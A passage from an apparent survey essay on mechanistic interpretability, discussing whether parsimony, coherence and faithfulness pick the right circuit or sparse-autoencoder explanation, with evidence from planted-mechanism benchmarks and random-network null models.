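The discovered circuits agree more often than random circuits of the same size. They look less stable in the first row because a random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches every part of the network and so always produces the same statement.

The 27% is also an average, and disagreement varied widely with circuit size. At each size up to 2,000 edges, between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed, while the discovered circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges always gave the same statement. Choosing a size therefore doesn't determine the explanation, at least for small circuits.

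Many of these circuits were poor explanations. About a third had just 10 edges, and circuits of the least accurate sizes were right about 51% of the time, little better than guessing between two names. A researcher who required high accuracy would have excluded the poor circuits, which would have removed some of the disagreement.

### Different circuits with the same function

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reaches a more reassuring conclusion from 75 circuits for continuing repeated sequences, found in five language models. The researchers varied only how common the words in the sequences were in the models' training data, and repeated each search with new samples. The overlap between circuits, measured as shared edges divided by all edges in either, ranged from 37% to 79%.

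To test whether the differences mattered, they took the edges the search had selected for only one group of words, such as rare ones, and added them to the edges common to every group. If these edges were a special mechanism for rare words, they should have helped mainly with rare words. Instead, the improvement on other words was 81% to 97% as large.

A control experiment showed that this test can detect different mechanisms. The researchers trained small networks to follow two rules, one that required copying from the prompt and one that required a memorised table, and confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different parts of the network. In this case, the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

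Mahale argues that the GPT-2 circuits are not interchangeable in this way, because whether one circuit gets a sentence right barely predicts whether another will. Mahale measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two circuits agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree, and found a value of 0.015.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples in the four larger models. This is weak evidence that the circuits work in the same way, because they were right about 88% to 96% of the time and would agree on roughly 79% to 92% of examples even if their mistakes were unrelated. The experiment that added edges is much better evidence.

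The remaining conflict probably reflects what the two studies varied and which circuits they accepted:

| | Mahale | *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What varied | Seven choices about method | How common the words were, and the sample |
| Accuracy of the circuits | From about 51% to 95%, depending on size | At least 80% of the full model's accuracy in the four larger models |
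| Test of whether circuits are equivalent | Same statement, and right on the same examples | Whether edges found for some words help with others |
| Task | Choosing the right name | Continuing a repeated sequence |

Two accurate circuits may well be versions of one mechanism if the same method found both, but may not be if different methods found them. Two circuits could also perform the same function in different layers. Mahale's statements would then differ even though the circuits were interchangeable.

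Neither study supports treating the smallest circuit as the right one. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the edges found for all five sets of words recovered only 14% to 71% of the full circuits' accuracy. Keeping every edge found for at least three of the five sets closed nearly all of the gap in the four larger models. The researchers recommend running the search several times and keeping the edges that most runs select, which selects edges for agreement between runs rather than for a small circuit.

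The paper also gives three possible explanations for the differences between circuits: the search may be unstable, several small circuits may describe the same computation, or the model may contain several independent pathways. Its results directly support the first two explanations but don't establish the third.

### Testing every subset of twelve neurons

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* picks 12 neurons for each question and tests all 4,096 subsets of them. This approach falls between listing every explanation of a toy network and sampling circuits from a large one.

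One question is "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and finding it requires first working out that the main character is Simba. When the experimenter replaced the activations of 12 neurons with their values from a question about who the main character is, the models answered "Simba". Replacing the activations of random neurons never had this effect. The smallest subset of the 12 that made a model prefer "Simba" had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in a third.

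In the first model, at least four different subsets of four neurons produced "Simba", so choosing the smallest subset doesn't leave a single candidate. Those four subsets share two neurons, but for some other questions, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed the preferred answer. This happened for 3 of the 10 questions where changing all 12 neurons changed the answer in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B.

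Non-overlapping subsets were more common when the model was unsure of its answer. They existed in 13 of 15 cases with a small margin between the two answers, and in 4 of 13 with a large one. This makes sense because a small change is enough to flip a close decision. The cut-off between small and large margins was chosen after some of the results had been seen, so the pattern needs confirming. If the pattern holds, whether an explanation looks unique depends partly on how confident the model is on the chosen example.

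The chosen neurons had almost the same effects when the question was reworded, but much smaller effects on other questions. They seem to be connected with the content of the question, even though no particular subset of them is necessary.

### When measures of simplicity disagree

A single measure of simplicity can leave several candidates, and different measures can also give conflicting results. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) compared two versions of GPT-2 small, both trained further on the same text. One was trained in the ordinary way and the other with adversarial training, which makes small changes to the network's representation of the input, chosen to cause mistakes, and trains the network to predict well despite them. Both versions picked the right name in over 99% of sentences.

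The adversarially trained version seemed simpler by its features. At the important positions in the sentences, 1,196 SAE latents were active at some point, compared with 1,612 in the standard version, or 26% fewer. By number of edges, the comparison depended on how faithful the circuit had to be:

| Faithfulness required | Edges, standard version | Edges, adversarially trained version |
| --- | --- | --- |
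| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The standard version has the smaller circuit at 70%. At 95%, the adversarially trained version's circuit is one eighth the size of the standard version's. Elimadi tried only certain edge counts, so the ties may hide small differences. The adversarially trained version also had the smaller circuit at 90% and 95% with other strengths of adversarial training and with a different body of text.

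Elimadi counts a circuit as real only if it is at least 85% faithful. By that standard, the two measures never rank the networks in opposite orders, but the number of latents still doesn't predict the tie at 85% or the size of the gap at 95%. Although the experiment compares two networks instead of two explanations of one network, it shows that a researcher can change which mechanism looks simpler by changing the faithfulness requirement.

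### Combining several criteria

If the criteria disagree, a researcher needs a way to combine them. Kuhn thought there were many reasonable ways to do this and no neutral way to choose between them. Okasha's *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (2011) raises the more worrying possibility that there is no reasonable way to combine them.

The argument uses a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Okasha treats each criterion as a voter who ranks the competing theories. A rule for combining the rankings should then meet four conditions:

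- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives an overall ranking whatever the criteria's rankings are.
- Weak Pareto: if every criterion ranks one theory above another, so does the overall ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two theories depends only on how each criterion orders those two.
- Non-dictatorship: no criterion always gets its way regardless of the others.

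Arrow proved that no rule can meet all four when there are at least three options. An invented case with three explanations of a network shows how the trouble arises:

| | Parsimony | Coherence | Faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

Preferring whichever of two explanations wins on more criteria does not pick out a best one here, because each explanation loses to another. A beats B on parsimony and faithfulness, B beats C on parsimony and coherence, and C beats A on coherence and faithfulness.

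Another rule is to add up each explanation's positions and choose the one with the lowest total. All three tie at 6. But suppose a researcher finds a mistake in C's labels and moves C to last place on coherence, behind A. The totals become 5 for A, 6 for B and 7 for C. A is now ahead of B although nobody has learned anything new about either, which violates the third condition.

Okasha points out that splitting a vague criterion into precise ones makes the problem harder, because each part then needs its own weight. In interpretability, "simplicity" could become three separate criteria (edge count, L0 and description length), and "coherence" could become at least three more.

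The theorem assumes that the rule uses only rankings. The economist Amartya Sen showed that richer information can avoid the impossibility result, and Okasha applies this to choosing among theories. If the criteria give scores, a rule can take into account how much better one explanation is than another. The scores don't need to share a unit. Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, explains that each score need only be non-negative and have a meaningful zero, so that a researcher can compare a percentage gain in simplicity with a percentage loss in fit. Bayesians use such a rule when they multiply a theory's prior probability by the probability of the data given that theory.

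Suppose the same three explanations have these scores, where coherence is the share of passages that a model classifies correctly using the explanation's labels. One rule multiplies coherence by faithfulness and divides by the number of edges. Two others give edges less weight by dividing by their square root or tenth root:

| | Edges | Coherence | Faithfulness | Divide by edges | Divide by square root | Divide by tenth root |
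| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 0.55 | 0.90 | **0.050** | 0.157 | 0.393 |
| B | 20 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.036 | **0.161** | 0.534 |
| C | 25 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.030 | 0.152 | **0.551** |

Each rule gives a definite ranking, which removes the cycle, but each ranks a different explanation first, which is Kuhn's original problem. Neither Arrow's theorem nor Sen's way of avoiding its result determines how much weight edges should have.

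The choice also depends on where the coherence scale starts. If guessing would classify half the passages correctly, a coherence of 0.55 is only slightly better than chance. Subtracting 0.5 from each score and doubling the result gives A a coherence of 0.1, B 0.8 and C 0.6, and the first rule then picks B instead of A. Stegenga, in a reply also called *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, doubts that scientists often have scores good enough for this approach, and Okasha agrees that in many cases they don't. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* instead proposes using the same set of grades for every criterion. Researchers would then have to agree on what counts as, say, "good" simplicity and "good" coherence.

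Another objection is that the first condition is too demanding, because a theory's simplicity doesn't depend on the data. A circuit with 10 edges will always have fewer than one with 20, so a rule doesn't need to handle the reverse case. If this objection is right, Arrow's theorem may not apply, and some acceptable rule may exist. But we still wouldn't know what the rule is, and the rankings in the example would still form a cycle.

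### Whether several good explanations are a fault

Having several explanations is sometimes harmless. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate using either Lagrangians or Hamiltonians. The two versions describe the world differently but make identical predictions.

When a mechanism is redundant, however, the smallest faithful circuit can leave out half of it, as happened with the identical circuits C₁ and C₂. Chen and colleagues make the related criticism that tests rewarding the smallest faithful circuit assume that removing more parts leads towards a single essential core.

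Having several explanations is a more serious problem when they contradict each other and someone has to act on one. Mahale's example is the European Union's AI Act, which requires companies to document the general logic of high-risk systems. Mahale proposes that a company should be able to rely on a claim about a circuit only if most defensible settings lead to it. Even the most lenient version of this proposal requires 80% of those settings to lead to the claim, but only 41% led to the leading claim about GPT-2 small. Regulators could get everyone to reach the same claim by fixing the settings in advance, but this would not make the claim more likely to be true.

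For the same reason, a criterion isn't better just because it always leaves one explanation, since alphabetical order does that too. Parsimony could leave several and still be a very good guide, for example if it reduced the 45,543 interpretations of the XOR network to 100 and the right one was usually among them. To test whether it does this, researchers need networks where they already know the right explanation.

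## Whether the criteria pick the right explanation when it is known

Researchers can test whether a criterion picks the right explanation by planting a mechanism in a network, collecting several explanations that fit the network's behaviour, and checking whether the criterion ranks the planted one first. Suppose they test 100 networks, each with four equally faithful circuits, and the smallest circuit is the planted one in 60 networks. Picking at random would succeed in about 25, so choosing the smallest circuit would be useful but often wrong.

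A wrong explanation is only weak evidence against the criterion, because the search may have missed the planted mechanism. In the most informative experiments, researchers therefore include the right explanation among the candidates by hand and check whether the criterion still ranks a wrong one above it.

### Wrong features with a lower error

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations from 50 known features. Each feature's direction is at right angles to all the others, and an activation is the sum of the features present. On average 11 features are present at once, so the true L0 is 11. Some features tend to occur together, and others tend to occur apart.

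They then trained SAEs to report different numbers of features:

| L0 of the SAE | What it learned |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | Mixtures of features in every latent |
| 11 | The 50 features exactly |
| 18 | Many correct latents, and some mixtures |

They also made an SAE by hand from the correct features and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its reconstruction error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the wrong features. Both have the same L0 and number of latents, so anyone choosing by sparsity and fit would pick the wrong one.

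Mixing lowers the error because it lets the SAE partly reconstruct features it can't represent separately. Suppose feature B is present in 20% of inputs that contain feature A and in 10% of those that don't. If the SAE can't represent B separately, its squared error is lowest when its output includes 0.2 of B for inputs with A and 0.1 of B for inputs without A. An SAE's decoder usually adds a fixed vector, called the bias, to every output. The bias can supply 0.1 of B, and A's latent can supply the other 0.1 when A is present, but then A's latent no longer represents only A. If the percentages were reversed, A's latent would contain −0.1 of B. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of Harry Potter.

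The same thing happens when an SAE has too few latents in total. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with one latent on two features. When the features were independent, the latent learned the first cleanly, and the bias contained 0.2 of the second feature, which was present in 20% of inputs. When the features were correlated, the latent usually mixed them.

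### What the theorems say

*Sparse but Wrong* also contains two theorems about low L0. The first concerns two features and an SAE that can use only one latent per input. In the example below, each feature has a size of 1 when present, and the mixed latent is three parts A to two parts B:

| Features present | Chance | Error with a pure A latent | Error with the mixed latent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
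| A only | 40% | 0 | 0.31 |
| A and B | 40% | 1 | 0.08 |
| Neither | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The second theorem covers any number of orthogonal features. If some inputs contain more features than the SAE can have active latents, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error. Adding 1% of B to A's latent lowers the squared error by about 0.02 on inputs where both features are present but only A's latent is active, and raises it by at most about 0.0002 on other inputs. Training that starts at the correct dictionary will therefore move away from it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw this in a model with five features when they started an SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8 instead of 2.

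The proof doesn't explain all the experimental results, though. It assumes an SAE without a bias, and it implies that adding a positive amount of the missing feature always helps, even if the two features are unrelated. In the experiments, unrelated features didn't mix, and negatively correlated features mixed with a negative sign. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that correlation determines the sign, but every quantity in that step of the proof is positive, so the sign can't change. The bias is a better explanation, since it can absorb the average amount of a missing feature and leave only the correlation for the latents to use.

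### How much simplicity to ask for

Researchers often compare types of SAE by plotting reconstruction error against L0, with lower values better on both. In the toy model, the trained SAEs had a lower error than the correct dictionary when L0 was below 11. A training method that always found the true features would look worse than existing methods on this kind of plot, and researchers would probably reject it.

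I don't think this counts against every use of parsimony. The correct dictionary reconstructs the activations almost perfectly once it has enough active latents to represent all the features present. A researcher who first required almost no error and then looked for the lowest L0 would probably have chosen 11. The problem arises when a researcher accepts more error in exchange for fewer active latents. Researchers always make that trade with language models, because their SAEs always leave some error, and nobody knows the true L0.

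Starting training with too low an L0 can also leave an SAE with wrong features even after the L0 is raised. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the L0 from 2 to 11 during training, the SAE kept many wrong features, but it learned the right ones when they lowered the L0 from 20 to 11.

As a correction, they propose measuring how similar the latents' directions are. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their directions become more similar. For instance, two otherwise unrelated latents that each contain 0.3 of a shared feature have a cosine similarity of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. The measure is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents. It was lowest at the true L0 in the toy model, and near the true L0 when they put the 50 features into 40 dimensions, where some overlap is unavoidable.

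They checked the measure on Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google. Nobody knows its true features, so they used over 100 tasks in which a classifier detects a labelled property of a text from a few latents. In the tested layers, the classifiers did best at an L0 of about 200, just above the point where similarity between latents began to rise sharply. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

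This check is only partly independent of simplicity. People made the labels without reference to L0, but SAEs that pack each concept into a few latents score better when the classifier may read only a few latents. The measure was also less precise than in the toy model. In one layer it stayed nearly flat over a wide range of L0, with its minimum somewhere in that range. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore recommend it mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low.

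### When the right L0 isn't enough

Knowing the true L0 doesn't guarantee success in a harder toy model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, put 3,200 features in random directions in a space of only 100 dimensions, with 20 present on average. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct L0:

| Type of SAE | Features recovered, all equally common | Features recovered, some much rarer than others |
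| --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

In the second setting, all four types explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, so reconstruction quality did not show which had found more features. TopK allows exactly 20 latents on every input, while BatchTopK only has to average 20 over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its stricter limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. If so, a stricter sparsity requirement helped here, even though both had the same L0.

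A larger benchmark also suggests that good fit can be misleading. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used 16,384 features, some of which can be present only when a broader one is, as "dog" requires "animal". The type of SAE with the lowest reconstruction error was poor at recovering features, and the type that recovered them best had a relatively high error. The lowest-error type picks latents one at a time, each to reduce the remaining error, and it seems to have exploited accidental overlaps between the features' directions.

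Most of these scores count a true feature as recovered if some latent points in nearly the same direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains that such a latent may still almost never be active when the feature is present, because the encoder selects other latents first. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that the L0 that gives the best directions can differ from the L0 at which latents are active at the right times.

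### Circuits of equal size

Researchers usually weigh parsimony against a measure of fit. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested that measure in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* by comparing circuits of the same size. They used four tasks in pretrained models with published circuits, and ten small networks from the InterpBench benchmark.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained these small networks to contain known circuits. They started with an algorithm and assigned each of its steps to a part of the network. They then swapped activations between two inputs and trained the network to match the algorithm's output after the same swap. They also trained the parts outside the circuit to have no effect on the output.

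Geng and colleagues scored each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts by how closely its output probabilities matched the full network's. They then used 100 new prompts to measure how often the circuit gave the same answer as the network (or, for one task, a valid answer). They counted an error whenever the more faithful circuit of a pair did worse on the new prompts. These are the results for circuits that four search methods found in the pretrained models, with signals from other inputs in place of the ablated ones:

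| Search method | Pairs ranked wrongly | Average loss on new prompts when wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

With 100 prompts, a loss of one or two points is one or two prompts, so many of these errors may be chance differences between nearly equal circuits. The two scores also measure different things, since a tiny change in probabilities can flip a close answer and a large one may not change the answer at all. But when Geng and colleagues made rival circuits by swapping parts of the published ones, about 12% of the errors under the same kind of ablation were losses of at least five points.

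The InterpBench networks allow a more direct test, because the planted circuit can be compared with altered copies of itself. When faithfulness was computed with values from other inputs, it ranked at most 9.3% of these pairs wrongly in any task, and the average loss was under half a point. When it was computed with zeros, it ranked 72% of the pairs wrongly in one task, with an average loss of 61 points. The planted circuit in that task agreed with the network on 99.9% of answers, so an altered copy could hardly agree more often, and the wrong rankings must nearly always have put the altered copy above the planted circuit.

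To find out why, Geng and colleagues took 100 wrongly ranked pairs and restored some of the network's own signals outside the circuits, leaving the circuits unchanged. In 96 cases, they found a set of signals that made the better circuit score higher on faithfulness, on new prompts as well. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough. This suggests that ablation puts a circuit in unfamiliar conditions, and that faithfulness partly measures how well the circuit works in them. But they tried up to 50 sets of signals for each pair. The same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how easily restored signals can overturn any ranking. They also point out that the restored signals may carry information that the circuit couldn't have computed on its own.

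Parsimony can't cause these errors, since both circuits in a pair are the same size, but the errors can still affect a choice based on parsimony. A researcher who wants the smallest circuit with 90% faithfulness first has to determine which circuits reach 90%. If zero ablation pushes the right circuit's score below that threshold, the researcher will exclude it before comparing sizes.

The test on new prompts has a weakness because it also uses ablation, feeding signals from other inputs into the circuit. Geng and colleagues say that a circuit can match the network's answers this way without being the actual mechanism. Their results include a sign of this problem. In nine of the ten InterpBench tasks, the circuits from EAP-IG agreed with the network more often on average than the planted circuit did, and in the tenth they tied. The discovered circuits may not be badly wrong, because Geng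 and colleagues had to expand the planted circuits for the comparison, in one case from 30 edges to 587. A discovered circuit of the same size could contain every edge that matters and fill the remaining space with more useful edges than those added to the planted circuit.

None of this work measures how often the smallest faithful circuit is the planted one. Geng and colleagues deliberately held size fixed to avoid confounding, which also prevented them from measuring the effect of parsimony.

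### Cases where simplicity worked

Researchers have also recovered planted mechanisms by favoring parsimony. In *Sparse but Wrong*, SAEs with the right L0 learned all 50 features. In *Feature Hedging*, a strong sparsity penalty sometimes stopped a latent from mixing two features that tend to occur together, because a mixed latent would be active more often. The penalty didn't help when the features tended not to occur together, or when one occurred only alongside the other.

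Parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simple components, has worked well in toy models. Bushnaq and colleagues report that such methods can identify known mechanisms that span several neurons or attention heads, need several dimensions, or share directions with other mechanisms. An earlier version found induction heads in a small transformer.

These successes are good evidence partly because researchers have other grounds for knowing a toy model's mechanisms, so the shortest description could have turned out to be wrong. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which describes an early version of the method, says it is reasonable to define a network's mechanisms as the components that minimise the description length of its behaviour, averaged over the data. In an ordinary network, where researchers lack those other grounds, this definition makes the shortest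 description correct automatically.

However, people often develop a method by adjusting it until it works on toy models. Success on those models is then weaker evidence than success on new ones. Bushnaq and colleagues also require components to survive ablation, so their results can't be attributed to parsimony alone.

There is much less evidence about coherence. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used the features from *SynthSAEBench* to check several popular scores for SAEs. At some settings, one score went down as recovery of the true features went up. Chanin couldn't test automated label scores this way, because the artificial features are directions with no meaning for a label to describe. Testing those scores would require planting a feature with a known meaning in a model that reads text.

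### What a planted mechanism can show about a natural one

These experiments partly build parsimony into the planted answers. The toy features are directions that add together, with only a few present at a time, which is exactly the kind of feature SAEs are designed to find. A sparse description is therefore correct by design, and the experiments test only whether the SAE finds the right one.

Smaller choices can also determine which method performs best. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) combined the same 16 directions in three coordinate systems to make three versions of the data, then trained on each version in all three systems. Recovery was always best when the training coordinates matched those used to make the data. Reporting only one version could therefore have made any of the three systems look best.

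InterpBench has a different bias, which would make parsimony look more reliable than it is. Gupta and colleagues trained the parts outside the circuit to have no effect, so these networks shouldn't contain backup heads like those in GPT-2 small. A benchmark without backups can't show when a small, faithful circuit is incomplete.

A success in a planted model therefore shows that a method can work when its assumptions hold. Suppose a method relies on four assumptions, such as that features are single directions and that few are present at once. If each has an 80% chance of being true of a language model, independently of the others, there is only a 41% chance that all four hold. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) drops the single-direction assumption and sets out to prove that when a feature needs several directions, the correct set of directions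 isn't even a local minimum of the standard SAE objective.

Failures may transfer to language models better than successes do, because conditions in the toy model already favour the method. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call *SynthSAEBench* a "controlled lower-bound test" for this reason. If SAEs fail when every feature is a single direction by construction, they are unlikely to work in a language model, where some features may not be. Such failures also undercut the common excuse that SAEs do badly on language models only because real features aren't single directions.

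But a toy model can be harder than a language model in some respects. Korznikov and colleagues placed features at random, while training might arrange a network's features so that the ones that often occur together overlap less. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated, and that real networks may contain "unknown unknowns". TopK's recovery fell from 99.9% to 43% just because some features became rarer, so a failure in one toy model may not even carry over to another.

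I would expect a failure to carry over to a real model when researchers know its cause and can find that cause in the real model. Mixing at low L0 meets this standard fairly well. It requires correlated features and more active features than the SAE's L0 allows, and language almost certainly provides both. There is also direct evidence for a related problem, having too few latents. Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2b, added 64 latents to each and continued training. If the old latents had contained parts of features that now had their own latents, they should lose those parts. They did, and the loss was greater than for random directions at every size up to 65,536 latents. In one case, the new latent was for stylesheet links in web pages, and the old latent that lost the most to it was for a more general kind of link.

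The errors in ranking circuits also seem to carry over from artificial networks to pretrained models. For circuits found by search methods and tested with values from other inputs, Geng and colleagues found ranking errors in 8.7% of pairs in InterpBench and 18.0% in the pretrained models. The tasks and networks differ, so this doesn't prove that natural mechanisms are harder to judge, but the results don't support the idea that the errors are peculiar to artificial networks.

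Researchers could make planted tests more independent of the criteria by planting mechanisms for which the simplest explanation should be wrong, such as large or redundant circuits. They could also plant features that are nearly all present at once, in which case any sparse features an SAE returned would be artifacts of the SAE.

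## Whether the criteria reject networks that have learned nothing

Tests with planted mechanisms show whether a criterion can identify a mechanism that exists. Researchers also need to know how often it accepts explanations of networks that have learned nothing. Suppose people can give coherent labels to 90% of the features found in a trained network. That is good evidence of learned features if they can label only 20% of the features found in networks with random weights, but almost no evidence if they can label 88%.

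The best-known test of this kind comes from neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis then identified parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several null models that could play the salmon's part in interpretability:

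- a network with the same architecture and random weights
- a trained network in which one block of layers has new random weights
- a trained network whose activations at one layer have been through a random rotation, which preserves distances but mixes up the neurons
- a copy of the network from early in training

For circuits, researchers can use random circuits of the same size, as Mahale did. These tests are independent of simplicity and coherence, because a researcher who randomised the weights already knows they are random.

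### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model. Embeddings are the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input.

| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
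| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random | Random |
| Re-randomised, except embeddings | Trained | Random |
| Untrained | Values before training | Values before training |
| Control | A new random vector each time a token appears | Trained |

Each weight in the re-randomised versions was drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained weights it replaced. The SAEs had an L0 of 32 active latents per token in every version, so L0 could not distinguish the versions.

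A language model wrote labels for 100 latents from each SAE, and Heap and colleagues scored them mainly by fuzzing, in which a model judges whether the marked words fit the label. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models. The random versions were also generally closer to the trained model than to the control in reconstruction quality.

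The versions did differ in how many different tokens activated each latent. Heap and colleagues measured this by entropy, which is 0 bits if a latent is active on one token and 3 bits if it is equally active on eight. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if later features are more abstract, but stayed low in the random models. One latent in an untrained model responded to the word "papers", and its label described academic papers, court documents and other written material. But one of its strongest examples was about abrasive papers, so the latent seems to have detected only the word, not the meaning described in its label.

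Heap and colleagues tested one family of models and used one model to write the labels. They claim only that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs find more in trained networks than in random ones, and they leave open whether SAEs do.

Korznikov and colleagues used a different null model, in which the language model was trained but parts of the SAE stayed random. In the version closest to a normal SAE, each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This version's average label score was 0.87, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs.

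These SAEs could still learn a good deal, so this is less damaging than it sounds. A direction that satisfies the limit can have a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to its starting point. Two random directions in the main model tested, which has 2,304 activations per layer, typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The encoder, which decides when a latent is active, was also free to learn.

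With the encoder's directions frozen instead, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, on a test where guessing scores 0.5. The average score therefore can't have been much above 0.79. Label scores reject some null models, but not those that keep enough structure from the text or leave the SAE enough freedom to learn.

### Errors that a statistical correction removes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates two kinds of false positive using BERT, an early language model from Google, with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then tested whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with whether the review was positive. Several correlations were statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold.

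Most of these correlations are probably flukes. Checking 50 directions in each of 12 layers makes 600 comparisons, and about 30 will pass a 5% threshold by luck. The standard correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, lowering it to about 0.008%. The researchers deliberately left this correction out and don't expect the correlations to remain significant with it.

They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a layer's activations, to predict whether a review was positive. It did better than chance on sentences it hadn't trained on. Correcting for multiple comparisons won't remove this result, because the random network does carry information about sentiment. "Wonderful" and "terrible" have different embeddings, and some of the difference survives the random layers. It would be wrong to conclude from the probe's accuracy that the network had learned to compute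 sentiment.

To catch this second kind of error, the paper proposes comparing the trained network with many random ones. If *B* is the number of random networks, the p-value is

(1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) ÷ (*B* + 1)

If 3 out of 100 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is 4 ÷ 101, or about 0.04. When the trained network is no different from the random ones, the p-value is 0.05 or lower at most 5% of the time.

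The researchers applied this to probes on trained networks, with 100 random networks for each task:

| What the probe predicts | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with random networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment, from BERT | Every layer does much better than guessing | No layer is significantly better |
| Parts of speech, from BERT | Accuracy is highest in the middle layers | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
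| Locations of places, from Pythia | Even the embeddings do much better than guessing | The final layers are significantly better |

BERT's advantage over the random networks on sentiment grew in later layers, so the sentiment result doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. For the location task, the random networks kept the trained embeddings, so the comparison measures what the trained layers add to them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%.

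A researcher may need both a stricter significance threshold and more random networks. Someone who tests 12 layers and divides the 5% threshold by 12 needs a p-value of about 0.004, which requires at least 239 random networks.

### Translations that can fit any algorithm

Some false positives come from the mapping between a network and an explanation. Méloux and colleagues tested whether an algorithm matches a network by making corresponding changes in both. This test requires a mapping that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables and back.

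Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if this map can be any invertible function, then every algorithm that solves a task matches every network that solves it, under these conditions:

- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with sentences.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
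- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.

An absurd algorithm could sort questions from statements using two variables, E and R. E is 1 if the sentence has an even number of words and 0 otherwise. R is 1 for questions with an even number of words and for statements with an odd number, and 0 otherwise. The algorithm answers "question" if E and R are equal. This always gives the right answer, although counting the words is pointless.

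Suppose a network sorts sentences correctly but never counts words. Its activations are different for every sentence, so a sufficiently complicated map can work like a lookup table that lists E and R for each one. "Where do you live?" has four words, so both variables are 1. If a researcher changes E to 0, the algorithm answers "statement". The map must then turn this new combination into activations, and it can use ones that make the network answer "statement". The network's answer changes as the algorithm predicted, but only because the map itself carries out the algorithm.

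The proof builds such a map layer by layer, using the spare neuron to store whatever the algorithm's variables leave out. The four-unit network described earlier doesn't meet the conditions, because many sentences produce identical activations in it. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random starting weights almost always give different inputs different activations, if one ignores rounding.

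The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but experiments produced similar results for networks that don't. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with random weights on completing a sentence with the right name, and matched an algorithm to them perfectly. In a smaller network trained to compare pairs of inputs, linear maps worked much less well in the third layer, while non-linear maps worked almost perfectly in all three. A researcher could therefore reach different conclusions about where the network stores a variable by changing the type of map.

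The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. The learned maps did poorly when the test sentences used names absent from the training sentences. One algorithm, which copies the first input, also stayed near 50% with every type of map tested, probably because the maps weren't powerful enough.

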